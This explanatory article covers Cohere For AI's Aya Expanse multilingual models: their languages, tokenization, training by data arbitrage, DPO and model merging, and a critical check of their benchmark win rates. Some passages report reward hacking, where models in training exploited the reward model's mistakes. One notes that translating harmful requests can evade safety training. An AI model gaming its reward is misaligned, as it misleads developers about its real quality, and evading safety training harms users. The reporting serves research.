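# Aya Expanse: Cohere For AI's 8B and 32B multilingual language models

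## What was released, and the problem it addressed

Aya Expanse is a pair of multilingual large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, released them on 24 October 2024 (the lab has since been renamed Cohere Labs). The 8B model has 8 billion parameters and the 32B model has 32 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Both models have open weights, meaning people can download the trained parameters, in this case from the hosting sites Hugging Face and Kaggle, and run the models on their own machines. The term doesn't imply that the training data is available or that the models can be used for any purpose, and the licence for Aya Expanse excludes commercial use.

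The technical report *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 5 December 2024) lists the 23 languages that the models serve. Thirteen are European: English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian, Russian, Ukrainian, Polish, Czech and Greek. Four are Middle Eastern: Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and Turkish. The other six are Hindi, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Korean, Japanese and Chinese (simplified and traditional).

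The larger model has 32 billion parameters, according to the technical report and SiliconANGLE's *Cohere announces Aya Expanse multilingual AI model family for researchers* (2024). VentureBeat's *Cohere launches new AI models to bridge global language divide* and a passage near the end of the launch post, Cohere's *Aya Expanse* (2024), mistakenly give the figure as 35 billion. The error is probably left over from the previous generation, whose larger model was that size.

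### How developers make and compare such models

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language but follows instructions poorly. Post-training is all the later work to make it follow them well. Aya Expanse's new work is in post-training, and its pre-trained base came from Cohere's existing Command series.

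Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example prompts, pairs each with a good answer, and adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more probable. Having people write the answers is slow and expensive, especially in 23 languages, so developers often take them from another model, called the teacher.

The next stage is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and the other worse. If a user asks in Turkish for a letter to their mother, the better answer might be a warm, idiomatic letter, and the worse one might read like a stiff translation from English. To mark thousands of such pairs without asking a person each time, developers use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers numerically for quality. The model being trained learns to produce answers that the reward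 model scores highly, even where those scores are mistaken. Cohere For AI used a reward model both to choose among answers from several teacher models (data arbitrage) and to build preference pairs. During the process, it also averaged the parameters of several trained models (model merging).

A common way to compare two models is the win rate. Both models answer the same prompts, a judge picks the better answer each time, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that one model wins. If there are no ties, 50% means the models are level. The judge may be a person or a language model, known as an LLM judge. Most of the headline figures for Aya Expanse come from an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. This makes testing in 23 languages affordable, but the results depend on how well GPT-4o judges the answers.

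### The language gap

Developers have built language models mostly around English and a few other languages with plenty of text online. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 73% of popular datasets for instruction training are primarily English. Dang and colleagues start from the resulting problem that a model does best in the languages it was trained on and worse in others.

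A model can perform much worse in languages it doesn't support. In *Aya 23*, Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues (2024) gave a translated multiple-choice exam to Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral that supports English, French, Italian, German and Spanish. It scored 64.9% in French, 41.8% in Arabic and 37.8% in Hindi, while random guessing would score about 25%. ChatGPT had translated the exam, so weak translations may account for part of the difference.

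Safety training also transfers poorly between languages. Cohere wrote at the launch that safety measures often overfit to the harms found in Western-centred datasets and frequently fail in multilingual settings. Dang and colleagues describe the resulting flaws as a problem for all users, which makes sense because anyone can run a harmful request through a translator. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), safety training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, even against the same categories of harm. Protection carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages (those with little digital text) connect only weakly with the internal patterns that models use to recognise harm in English. This is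 a likely explanation for the failures, but the evidence is correlational and does not prove the cause.

The last part of the problem is that some languages need more tokens than others to express the same content. Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of one or a single byte. Developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary by merging sequences that occur often in a sample of text, so a common English word tends to become one token, while a word from a language that was scarce in the sample breaks into many. Using a model in a language that needs more tokens is more expensive because commercial services charge by the token, and slower because models generate answers one token at a time. Less text also fits within the fixed number of tokens that a model can take into account.

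Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, measured this penalty on 120 short texts from beginners' programming lessons, which they translated from English into five languages. On average, the Hindi versions needed 1.72 times as many tokens as the English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and 4.86 times as many with that of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight Chinese model. At the second ratio, a 128,000-token limit fits only as much text in Hindi as about 26,000 tokens would in English. For Arabic the ratios were 1.44 and 1.70. So the penalty depends heavily on the developer's choices, and a developer can reduce it.

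Aya Expanse does fairly well here, at least where researchers have measured it. Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fertility*, counted tokens per word in news text for six tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | English | Spanish | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.89 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 2.21 |
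| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23 | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.23 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.25 | 1.61 | 1.68 | 2.40 |

A French word takes about 15% more tokens than an English one with Aya Expanse's tokenizer and about 36% more with Llama's. But both are among the best-served languages on the list. Nayeem and colleagues separately tested 1,000 common words per language and counted how many each tokenizer kept as single tokens. Hindi had the fewest of the seven languages tested on every tokenizer, including Aya Expanse's.

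### From 101 languages to 23

The Aya project's first model, Aya 101, covered far more languages than Aya Expanse. It came out in February 2024 with 13 billion parameters and 101 languages, 51 of which Üstün and colleagues class as lower-resourced. Part of its training data came from a year-long volunteer effort in which 2,997 people from 110 countries wrote and corrected examples in their own languages. The lab had to build on mT5, which was dated by 2024, because it was one of the few pre-trained models that covered all 101 languages.

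Aya 23, released in May 2024 in 8B and 35B sizes, covers 23 languages instead of 101, which leaves more capacity for each. Aryabumi and colleagues present it as an experiment in depth versus breadth. All the languages in a model share a fixed number of parameters, and beyond some point each added language makes the model worse at the others, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

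*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) has since measured the effect in 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. It compared multilingual models with single-language models of the same size and found that prediction error rose as languages were added, though less so in larger models. But related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, and pairs that share a script did better on average than pairs that do not. Possible remedies therefore include covering fewer languages, building a bigger model, and grouping languages that help one another.

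Aya 23 outperformed its predecessor, Aya 101, in the languages that both covered. The 8B model scored 48.2% on the translated exam against 41.1% for the larger Aya 101, and 36.6% against 8.1% on school mathematics problems. Paid annotators in five languages preferred its answers in 50.8% of comparisons and Aya 101's in 35.6%; the rest were ties. The lab also replaced mT5 with a far stronger Command model, so these results do not show how much the shorter list of languages contributed. Aryabumi and colleagues credit the new base model for much of the gain in mathematics.

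Aya 23 had no targeted safety training, and GPT-4 rated 51.9% of the 8B model's responses to a set of adversarial prompts as harmful, compared with 26.2% for the 35B model. Aya Expanse kept the same 23 languages and concentrated on post-training. Cohere Labs' model card for *aya-expanse-32b* lists safety tuning among the additions.

The lab chose the 23 languages because they were in the pre-training data of Cohere's Command R, not for their number of speakers or level of need. It kept to them because a language is hard to add after pre-training. Aryabumi and colleagues estimate that these languages cover about half the world's population, but acknowledge that the selection underrepresents the languages of Asia and Africa. It includes no language native to sub-Saharan Africa. Hindi is the only language from India, and Bengali, Tamil and Urdu are missing. Aya 101 had covered Hausa, Igbo, Gujarati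 and Sinhala, but their speakers gained nothing from the move to fewer languages unless they also use one of the 23.

Those speakers also tend to face the worst tokenization. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that Amharic takes 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English on the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5. This ratio overstates the difference in cost if Amharic needs fewer words to say the same thing, but the gap is still large. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech translation that used the 32B model, describes all 23 of Aya Expanse's languages as high-resource or mid-resource. Aya Expanse therefore addresses the gap between English and 22 other languages that already have a fair amount of digital text. The problem that Dang and colleagues described remains for languages outside those 23.

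### Specifications, and what Cohere has not disclosed

Both models accept and produce only text. Cohere's documentation page, *Aya Expanse*, lists a context length of 8K tokens for the 8B model and 128K for the 32B, with a maximum output of 4K tokens for each. Context length is the amount of text a model can handle at once, including both the prompt and the answer. If both models split text into tokens at the rates Nayeem and colleagues measured, 8,000 tokens hold roughly 6,500 words of English news or 5,600 of French, and 128,000 hold about 100,000 words of English. Working with long documents therefore requires the 32B. The 8B is easier to run on consumer machines, where Aryabumi and colleagues note that models above 13 billion parameters are hard to use.

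Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Like Aya 23, they use SwiGLU activations, rotary position embeddings and grouped-query attention, which saves memory while the models are running.

Much less is public about how Cohere trained the models. Dang and colleagues write only that the pre-training data included text from the 23 languages. The main text of their report doesn't give the amount of data, list its sources or break it down by language. It also doesn't state how many examples were used in post-training, which teacher models supplied the answers, or how much computing power the work took. The reward model, on which both the fine-tuning data and the preference pairs depend, is described only as "internal". *Hearing to Translate* also notes that the size of the training data is not public.

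The lab had disclosed more about Aya 23 seven months earlier. Aryabumi and colleagues reported 55.7 million examples built from templates, 1.1 million translated, 1.63 million synthetic and 55,000 written by people. They also gave the number of training steps, the batch size, the learning rate and the type of chip.

Cohere states in its documentation that the multilingual instruction data used to develop the Aya Expanse models is available for download. This most likely refers to the Aya collection, the 513 million examples that the lab released with Aya 101. If the statement is meant to cover all the data, it is hard to reconcile with the technical report. The method described there relies on newly generated answers and preference pairs, but Dang and colleagues announce the release of only the two sets of weights and a translated test set, m-ArenaHard. An outside team can run, test and further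 train the models, but it would have to find its own teacher models, reward model and prompts to repeat the original training.

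## How the models were trained, step by step

Cohere For AI began with data arbitrage, then moved to preference training, and merged models during both stages. Dang and colleagues describe each step briefly and refer readers to earlier studies by Cohere researchers for details. Those studies applied the techniques to Aya 23 8B, so they show what each technique can do, but not how much it improved Aya Expanse.

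### Data arbitrage

Cohere For AI used several teacher models to generate fine-tuning data, because no available teacher is good at all 23 languages and a model trained on only one teacher's answers copies its weaknesses along with its strengths. Using several teachers was also meant to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained heavily on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of what people write. The lab first trained a pool of models for different groups of languages. Every model in the pool then answered each prompt, an internal reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one went into the fine-tuning data.

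Suppose a prompt asks, in Turkish, for a note thanking a neighbour who fed the cat. A teacher model specialised in a group of languages that includes Turkish writes a natural note. A general multilingual teacher writes a correct but stiff one, and a teacher that is strongest in English switches to English halfway through. The reward model scores the notes 0.82, 0.61 and 0.17 (invented numbers), so the natural note becomes the training example. If the prompt had been in English, the third teacher might have scored highest.

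The reward model is the weak point. If it scores a fluent answer with a false claim above a plain correct one, the false claim goes into the training data.

Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Arbitrage*, tested the idea in seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Turkish and Ukrainian. They translated 10,000 English prompts into the other six, which made 70,000 in all, and fine-tuned Aya 23 8B on the answers. Their pool held nine models. Three were general (Aya 23 8B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B), four covered groups of languages, and two specialised in Chinese and Turkish. They compared three ways of routing a prompt to a teacher:

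- Fixed routing uses the prompt's language to pick a teacher, so the developer must already know which model is good at what.
- Reward-based routing, which Aya Expanse uses, collects an answer from every teacher and keeps the best.
- Learned routing trains a small model to predict from the prompt alone which teacher would score highest, and only that teacher answers.

For comparison, they also trained students on a single teacher's answers. GPT-4 judged the results on 200 held-out prompts per language. The table gives each routed student's win and loss percentages, and the rest are ties.

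| Routing method | Against the Aya 23 student | Against the Llama 3 student | Against the Gemma 2 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 53.6 to 35.0 | 53.5 to 37.9 | 47.9 to 42.2 |
| Reward-based | 57.9 to 31.6 | 55.3 to 33.8 | 49.3 to 38.5 |
| Learned | 50.9 to 35.0 | 50.9 to 41.1 | 45.0 to 43.6 |

In the abstract, Odumakinde and colleagues describe the study's best-known figure, 56.5%, as the maximum gain over the best single teacher. In the introduction, they call it the average gain and give 28.1% for the best single teacher. The introduction is right. Both percentages measure how far the reward-based student's wins exceeded its losses. Averaged over the three opponents, it won about 54.2% of comparisons and lost 34.6%, so wins were roughly 56% higher. Against the student of Gemma 2, the best single teacher, it won 49.3% and lost 38.5%, a difference of 28.1%. In percentage points, the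 average lead is 19.5 and the lead over Gemma 2's student is 10.8, which is still a solid result. *Multilingual Arbitration*, the conference version by Odumakinde, D’souza and colleagues (2025), leaves the 56.5% out of the abstract.

The answers selected by the reward model show why a mixed pool helps. Llama 3 supplied 60% of those in English, and Aya 23 supplied 53% of those in Arabic. The Chinese specialist supplied 30.7% of the Chinese answers, but the Turkish specialist supplied only 0.6% of the Turkish ones, so relying on the specialists would have been a poor choice for Turkish. Writing answers directly in each language also helped, as a student trained on Llama 3's own answers in each language beat one trained on translations of its English answers by 55.7% to 37.4%.

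It is unclear whether arbitrage helps the least-resourced languages most. Odumakinde and colleagues report the largest gains for Turkish and Ukrainian, the least-resourced languages in their test. But their breakdown by language shows the largest gains over single teachers in Chinese (114.5%) and Arabic (75.7%), both of which they class as high-resource. Ukrainian followed at 59.9%, while Turkish gained 52.2%, less than English. They also acknowledge that the method is not feasible for languages with very little data, because no teacher model produces good enough text in them.

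The main practical drawback is having to generate answers that the developer then throws away. Odumakinde and colleagues count nine answers per prompt, but their list of the models available in each language has only three to five, which would make about 290,000 answers for the 70,000 prompts. They describe learned routing as nine times more efficient, but this leaves out the router's training, for which every teacher had to answer another 60,419 prompts. Learned routing saved little or no computation at the scale of this experiment, though it would save more on a much larger set of prompts.

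Arbitrage also made answers longer. The reward-based student averaged 164 tokens per answer, compared with about 145 for the single-teacher students and 77 for the original Aya 23 8B. Since LLM judges tend to rate longer answers higher, some of the measured gain may come from length.

### Preference training

The lab reused the scored answers from arbitrage to build preference pairs. For each prompt, it paired the highest-scoring answer, marked as the better one, with the lowest-scoring answer. In the Turkish example, the natural note would be paired with the one that lapsed into English, and the stiff note would not be used. This stage is called offline because the answers already existed and came from other models.

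The lab trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a prompt x with a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(y₊|x) / p₀(y₊|x) ) − log( p(y₋|x) / p₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, usually made when the stage began. The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since the copy was made, so the loss falls when the better answer's ratio rises relative to the worse one's.

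The coefficient β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. At the start both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss drops to 0.41 with β at 0.5, but only to 0.63 with β at 0.1. A large β therefore makes the loss level off early, which keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small β lets training keep moving it away. The model has to move far enough to learn from the data, but moving too far can damage its fluency.

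The formula counts only the gap between the two answers. Its weakness is that the loss can therefore fall even while the better answer becomes less likely, as long as the worse answer's likelihood falls more.

Offline pairs are also limited because they contain other models' mistakes. The model being trained may never make those mistakes, and it may make others that the pairs don't include. The lab therefore followed the offline stage with online DPO. The current model wrote several answers to each prompt, an internal reward model ranked them, and the current model trained on the resulting pairs. The updated model then wrote new answers for the next round.

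Dang and colleagues found that offline training followed by online training worked better than either alone, though the main text of their report gives no figures for this. They stopped after three online rounds for both model sizes. Further rounds brought minimal gains, required retuning settings such as β, and sometimes led to reward hacking, in which a model exploits the reward model's mistakes.

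The evidence for online training comes from *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by an overlapping team. The team built its pairs differently, translating about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collecting two answers to each. Cohere's Command R+ wrote one answer directly in the target language, and the weaker Command wrote the other in English for machine translation. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so the pairs mostly taught the model to avoid text that reads like a translation. The team needed a special exception to Cohere's terms of use, which prohibit training on its models' output and would also apply to anyone copying the method with the same teachers.

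The study compared offline DPO with an online method called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). In RLOO the model writes several answers to a prompt, two in this case, and training compares each one's score with the average score of the others. It makes answers that beat this average more likely and the rest less likely. These are the results against the original Aya 23 8B, averaged over 23 languages:

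| Training pairs | Offline DPO, wins to losses (%) | Online RLOO, wins to losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000, English only | 43.3 to 40.6 | 46.4 to 38.9 |
| 50,000, five languages | 43.8 to 39.1 | 54.4 to 35.8 |
| 50,000, all 23 languages | 47.0 to 37.1 | 54.0 to 38.0 |
| 230,000, all 23 languages | 50.2 to 39.0 | 53.4 to 37.0 |

The study's headline 54.4% win rate is the five-language result. The model lost only 35.8% of comparisons, and the rest were ties. In the abstract, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues attribute both this win rate and a 69.5% win rate against Google's Gemma 1.1 to a single model, but their tables show that the 69.5% belongs to the model trained on 230,000 pairs.

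Online training outperformed offline training with every set of preference pairs, and it generalized better to languages outside the training data. The model trained online in five languages won 54.9% of comparisons in the other 18 languages and lost 35.5%, so developers may not need preference pairs in every language.

This supports online training in general more than the exact recipe of Aya Expanse, which used online DPO instead of RLOO. The study did not test online DPO, so its comparison mixes the effects of the answers' source and the training algorithm. The lab may have preferred online DPO because it is simpler to run. RLOO needs the reward model in memory and fresh answers throughout training, while with DPO in rounds, the answers can be generated and scored before each round.

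In the same study, the online run on 230,000 pairs got markedly worse after half a pass through the data. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the model was exploiting the reward model in languages it scores less reliably. The reward model had agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of rankings across the 23 languages. But this test used answers from Command and Command R+, which differ quite a lot in multilingual ability, and did not check the rankings against human judgement.

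The other problem is that preference training can make answers longer. On a summarisation test, answers averaged 138 tokens from the original model, 171 from the RLOO model and 234 from the DPO model, so length is unlikely to explain RLOO's advantage over DPO. But Aya Expanse used only DPO for its preference training, and the main text of its report doesn't include answer lengths.

### Model merging

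Training one model on everything means deciding how much of each language and task to include, and testing each mixture takes a full training run. Merging avoids some of this work. The developer trains several models separately and combines their parameters afterwards. The simplest method is a weighted average:

θ(merged) = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Each θ is the full set of one model's parameters, and each α is that model's weight. If a parameter is 0.20 in one model and 0.50 in another, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the merged value is 0.29. The models must have the same architecture, and they usually share a starting point, because otherwise the same parameter may have a different function in each.

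The lab merged models during the arbitrage stage and again at each round of preference training. To get good models that differed enough to be worth merging, Dang and colleagues trained them on different language families. They rejected a separate model for each language because it would lose the benefit of training related languages together. Every group included English, Spanish and French to make the merging more robust. They also merged checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in the same training run.

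Cohere For AI tried three alternatives to the weighted average. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, which preserves more of their geometry. TIES discards small parameter changes, uses the models' combined changes to decide whether each remaining parameter should go up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE-TIES drops some of the changes at random before applying TIES. The weighted average gave the most consistent results, and the lab used it throughout. Merging helped the 32B model up to three times as much as the 8B, but the paper's main text does not give the underlying gains.

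In a separate study, the best method depended on the goal. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained one version of Aya 23 8B for general use and another for safety, then merged them. They compared the result with a single model trained on a mixture containing 15% safety data. The table shows the win rate and the reduction in harmful answers, both measured against the original model and averaged over six languages.

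| Method | Harm reduction, fine-tuned models | Win rate, fine-tuned models | Harm reduction, DPO models | Win rate, DPO models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed data, no merging | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

TIES was the best method for safety among the DPO models and the worst among the fine-tuned ones. SLERP was the only method that beat mixed data in all four columns. The weighted average, which the lab chose for Aya Expanse, improved general quality but reduced safety somewhat for both the DPO and fine-tuned models. Aya Expanse merged models for different languages, not a safety model with a general one, so this result doesn't show that the lab chose the wrong method. But a developer who reuses the recipe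 should measure safety again after each merge. Aakanksha and colleagues used an open-source library, mergekit, and searched over just five weights (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1), so repeating their comparison takes little work once the separate models exist.

### What each step added

Dang and colleagues compared the 8B model at different stages of training with Gemma 2 9B, one of its strongest competitors, on m-ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts in 23 languages.

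| Model or stage | Win rate against Gemma 2 9B | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 39.1% | |
| Aya Expanse 8B after fine-tuning on arbitrage data | 48.2% | +9.1 |
| After merging | 53.3% | +5.1 |
| After offline and online preference training | 60.4% | +7.1 |

The changes add up to 21.3 points. Dang and colleagues give the total as 20.3, which must be a slip, since 60.4 minus 39.1 is also 21.3.

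The last two gains are easier to interpret because each is measured between successive stages of the same model. But the 5.1-point gain reflects only the merging done at the fine-tuning stage. The lab merged again in every round of preference training, so some of the final 7.1 points may also come from merging.

Dang and colleagues present the first gain as a demonstration of arbitrage, but it cannot be credited to arbitrage alone because the two models differ in other ways. Aya 23 came out in May 2024, while Aya Expanse builds on a Command series that they call "recent", linking to Cohere's August 2024 release. The pre-trained base had therefore probably changed, and so had the fine-tuning data, which for Aya 23 consisted largely of examples built from templates. To isolate the effect of arbitrage, the lab would have had to fine-tune the new base on the same prompts with answers from a single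 teacher, and it reports no such test.

The best substitute is the larger experiment in *Multilingual Arbitration*, which kept Aya 23 8B as the student. Odumakinde and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1.36 million prompts in 23 languages, with larger teachers that included Command R+, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Large 2. The fine-tuned model beat the original Aya 23 8B by 61.5% to 30.9% and Gemma 2 9B by 50.1% to 43.2%. Fine-tuning on arbitrage data can therefore produce a large gain without a new base model. But the test used easier prompts than m-ArenaHard, and the gain over the original model reflects the extra training as well as the choice of teachers. Arbitrage probably made a real contribution, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the 9.1 points it explains.

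The mathematics scores are another reason to suspect that more than the preference training changed. Aya Expanse 8B scored 67.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 36.6% for Aya 23 8B, and Dang and colleagues credit the improved post-training. But when Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues applied preference training to Aya 23 8B, its score fell slightly, to 36.1% with DPO and 35.1% with RLOO. Their preference pairs came from general prompts, so other pairs might have worked better, but much of Aya Expanse's gain probably came from the new fine-tuning data, the new base model or both.

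## Checking the claimed results

The win rates that Cohere published at launch, and those that track the 8B model through its training, come from one test, m-ArenaHard. Google's software translated most of the test's prompts and a language model judged the answers, so both the translations and the judgments need checking before anyone relies on the results.

### How m-ArenaHard works

Cohere For AI started from Arena-Hard-Auto, an existing set of 500 English prompts chosen to be difficult, varied and good at separating strong models from weaker ones. The lab used Google Translate to translate them into Aya Expanse's other 22 languages. To compare two models, it had both answer all 500 prompts in each language, 11,500 in total, and GPT-4o picked the better answer each time. The headline figure is the average win rate across the 23 languages.

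The original Arena-Hard-Auto compares every model with stored answers from an early version of GPT-4 and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Dang and colleagues instead compared Aya Expanse directly with each rival and used GPT-4o, a newer model that they considered a better judge. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with published Arena-Hard-Auto scores.

Translating one set of prompts takes little effort and gives every language the same test. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) translated English prompts for that reason in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, a Cohere study of safety training, but warned that translation can introduce artefacts and lose nuances. A request to fix the grammar of an English sentence, for example, may make little sense once Google Translate has turned the sentence into Korean. The prompts also reflect what people ask in English, which may not be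 what people ask in Korean. Both models in a comparison get the same flawed prompts, so the flaws don't obviously favour either. Translation could still help Aya Expanse a little if its training included many translated prompts, as Aya 23's did.

### The win rates

The rivals come from Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama), Mistral (Ministral and Mixtral) and the Chinese company Alibaba (Qwen).

| Aya Expanse model | Rival | Aya Expanse's win rate | Languages the rival officially supports |
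|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.7% | 29 |
| 8B | Gemma 2 9B | 60.4% | No multilingual claim |
| 8B | Ministral 8B | 63% | 10 |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6% | 8 |
| 32B | Gemma 2 27B | 51.8% | No multilingual claim |
| 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 53.6% | 29 |
| 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0% | 8 |
| 32B | Mixtral 8x22B | 76.6% | 5 |

The Ministral figure comes from *Import AI 389* (Clark, 2024), a newsletter published days after the launch. Clark reports 70.6% as 70% and 51.8% as 51%, apparently dropping the decimals, so the exact Ministral figure is probably between 63.0% and 63.9%.

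Cohere seems to have first published the Qwen comparisons in December, in the technical report. Its launch post lists Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, as does the coverage by SiliconANGLE, VentureBeat and Clark. The Cohere Labs model card lists Qwen 2.5 32B, but the lab has revised the card since the launch. Qwen 2.5 had been out since September. At launch, Cohere reported win rates of 60.4% to 70.6% for the 8B model. Its win rate against Qwen 2.5 7B was lower, at 55.7%.

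### Testing the win rates

The lab also tried the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as a judge in place of GPT-4o. The 8B model's win rate against Gemma 2 9B was then 9.3 percentage points higher, which would make it 69.7%, and the difference reached about 10 points elsewhere. Dang and colleagues treated this as bias towards Aya Expanse and published the lower GPT-4o figures. That was the cautious choice, but the disagreement doesn't prove that GPT-4o is right. Changing the judge also moved the result by more than twice the 32B model's lead over Gemma, Qwen or Llama.

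Settling the matter would take human judges, but Dang and colleagues report no human comparisons for Aya Expanse. They rely on a finding by Üstün and colleagues, from work on the older Aya 101, that LLM judges and human annotators agree closely in multilingual tests. The training may also have favoured this kind of judge. In Cohere's earlier study of preference training, the reward model usually agreed with GPT-4 Turbo. If the internal reward model for Aya Expanse was similar, the lab trained its models towards answers that OpenAI's models tend to prefer. Longer answers may also have helped the models' results, since Cohere's techniques lengthened answers in earlier experiments and Dang and colleagues mention no correction for length.

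Aya Expanse is also compared with models that don't officially support most of its 23 languages. Mixtral supports only five of them, so 78% of its comparisons are in the other 18. Llama 3.1 supports eight languages, but one is Thai, which Aya Expanse doesn't cover, so 16 of the 23 are unsupported. The comparison is fair for someone who needs a model in Greek or Korean, but it is weaker evidence that Cohere's training method is better, because part of the lead comes from the other developers having focused on different languages.

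Official support is only a rough guide, though. Google makes no multilingual claim for Gemma 2, yet the 27B version came closest to matching Aya Expanse 32B. The best reply to the objection is that Aya Expanse 8B also beat Gemma 2 9B in English, which is Gemma's main language and where the prompts are untranslated. It won in the seven other languages for which Dang and colleagues show separate results, too. They write that the models do well in each of the 23 languages, but show per-language results for only one pair of models.

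Sampling error matters most for the 32B, whose leads are small. For n independent comparisons and a win rate p, the standard error is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If all 11,500 comparisons are independent, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. The 51.8% win rate against Gemma 2 27B is then almost four standard errors above an even split, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 11,500 comparisons are 500 prompts repeated in 23 languages, and a model that writes the better program when asked in Polish will probably write the better one when asked in Czech. If all translations of a prompt always gave the same result, there would be only 500 independent comparisons and the standard error would be 2.2 points. The 1.8-point lead would then be less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

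The real value is somewhere between these extremes. It depends on ρ, the average correlation between the results for two translations of the same prompt:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / 500 × (1 + 22ρ) / 23 )

The 32B's lead over Gemma 2 27B is at least two standard errors above 50% only if the correlation ρ is below about 0.12. Dang and colleagues don't report ρ, though anyone with the individual judgements could calculate it. In the worst case, the 32B's leads over Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B also fall within two standard errors of 50%, but its lead over Mixtral and all four of the 8B's leads do not. The safest reading is that the 32B is roughly level with its three strongest rivals on this test. That is still a good result against Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

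Because the lab released m-ArenaHard, a reader can repeat the test in the language they care about. They would generate answers from Aya Expanse and a rival model, show the judge each pair in both orders, and record the length of each answer. Adding a second judge from another company and having a native speaker rate a sample of the pairs would help. Each language has 500 prompts, so the standard error is 2.2 points, and a lead of less than about 4.5 points could be due to chance.

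### The Dolly test

The lab also compared the models on 200 prompts held out from Dolly-15k, a public collection of instructions and answers. Annotators chose prompts without references to particular cultures or places. Professionals corrected the machine translations in six languages, but one of these is Serbian, which Aya Expanse doesn't cover. That leaves 17 of the model's 23 languages with uncorrected translations.

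Aya Expanse did much better here. The 8B won 83.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, and the 32B won 89.9% with Mixtral 8x22B, each 13.3 points higher than on m-ArenaHard. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the easier prompts and to the lab's use of other instructions from the Dolly collection in training. Aya Expanse had trained on the same kind of request, though not on the test prompts themselves, and its rivals may not have. The m-ArenaHard figures are therefore the better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar prompts.

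### Preferred answers and correct answers

Academic benchmarks avoid the problem of the judge, because each question has a known answer or a reference translation. The results are more mixed.

| Model | Translation (chrF++) | Translation (xCOMET) | MGSM | Global-MMLU | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 57.2 | 93.2 | 67.0 | 53.7 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.0 | 91.8 | 59.6 | 62.6 | 73.5 |
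| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.8 | 71.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 54.5 | 69.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 41.6 | 86.3 | 55.1 | 52.3 | 70.8 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 58.8 | 93.5 | 73.4 | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.0 | 92.0 | 61.5 | 68.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 45.9 | 76.2 | 59.7 | 75.0 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.2 | 88.3 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 50.8 | 83.2 | 68.1 | 63.1 | 71.9 |

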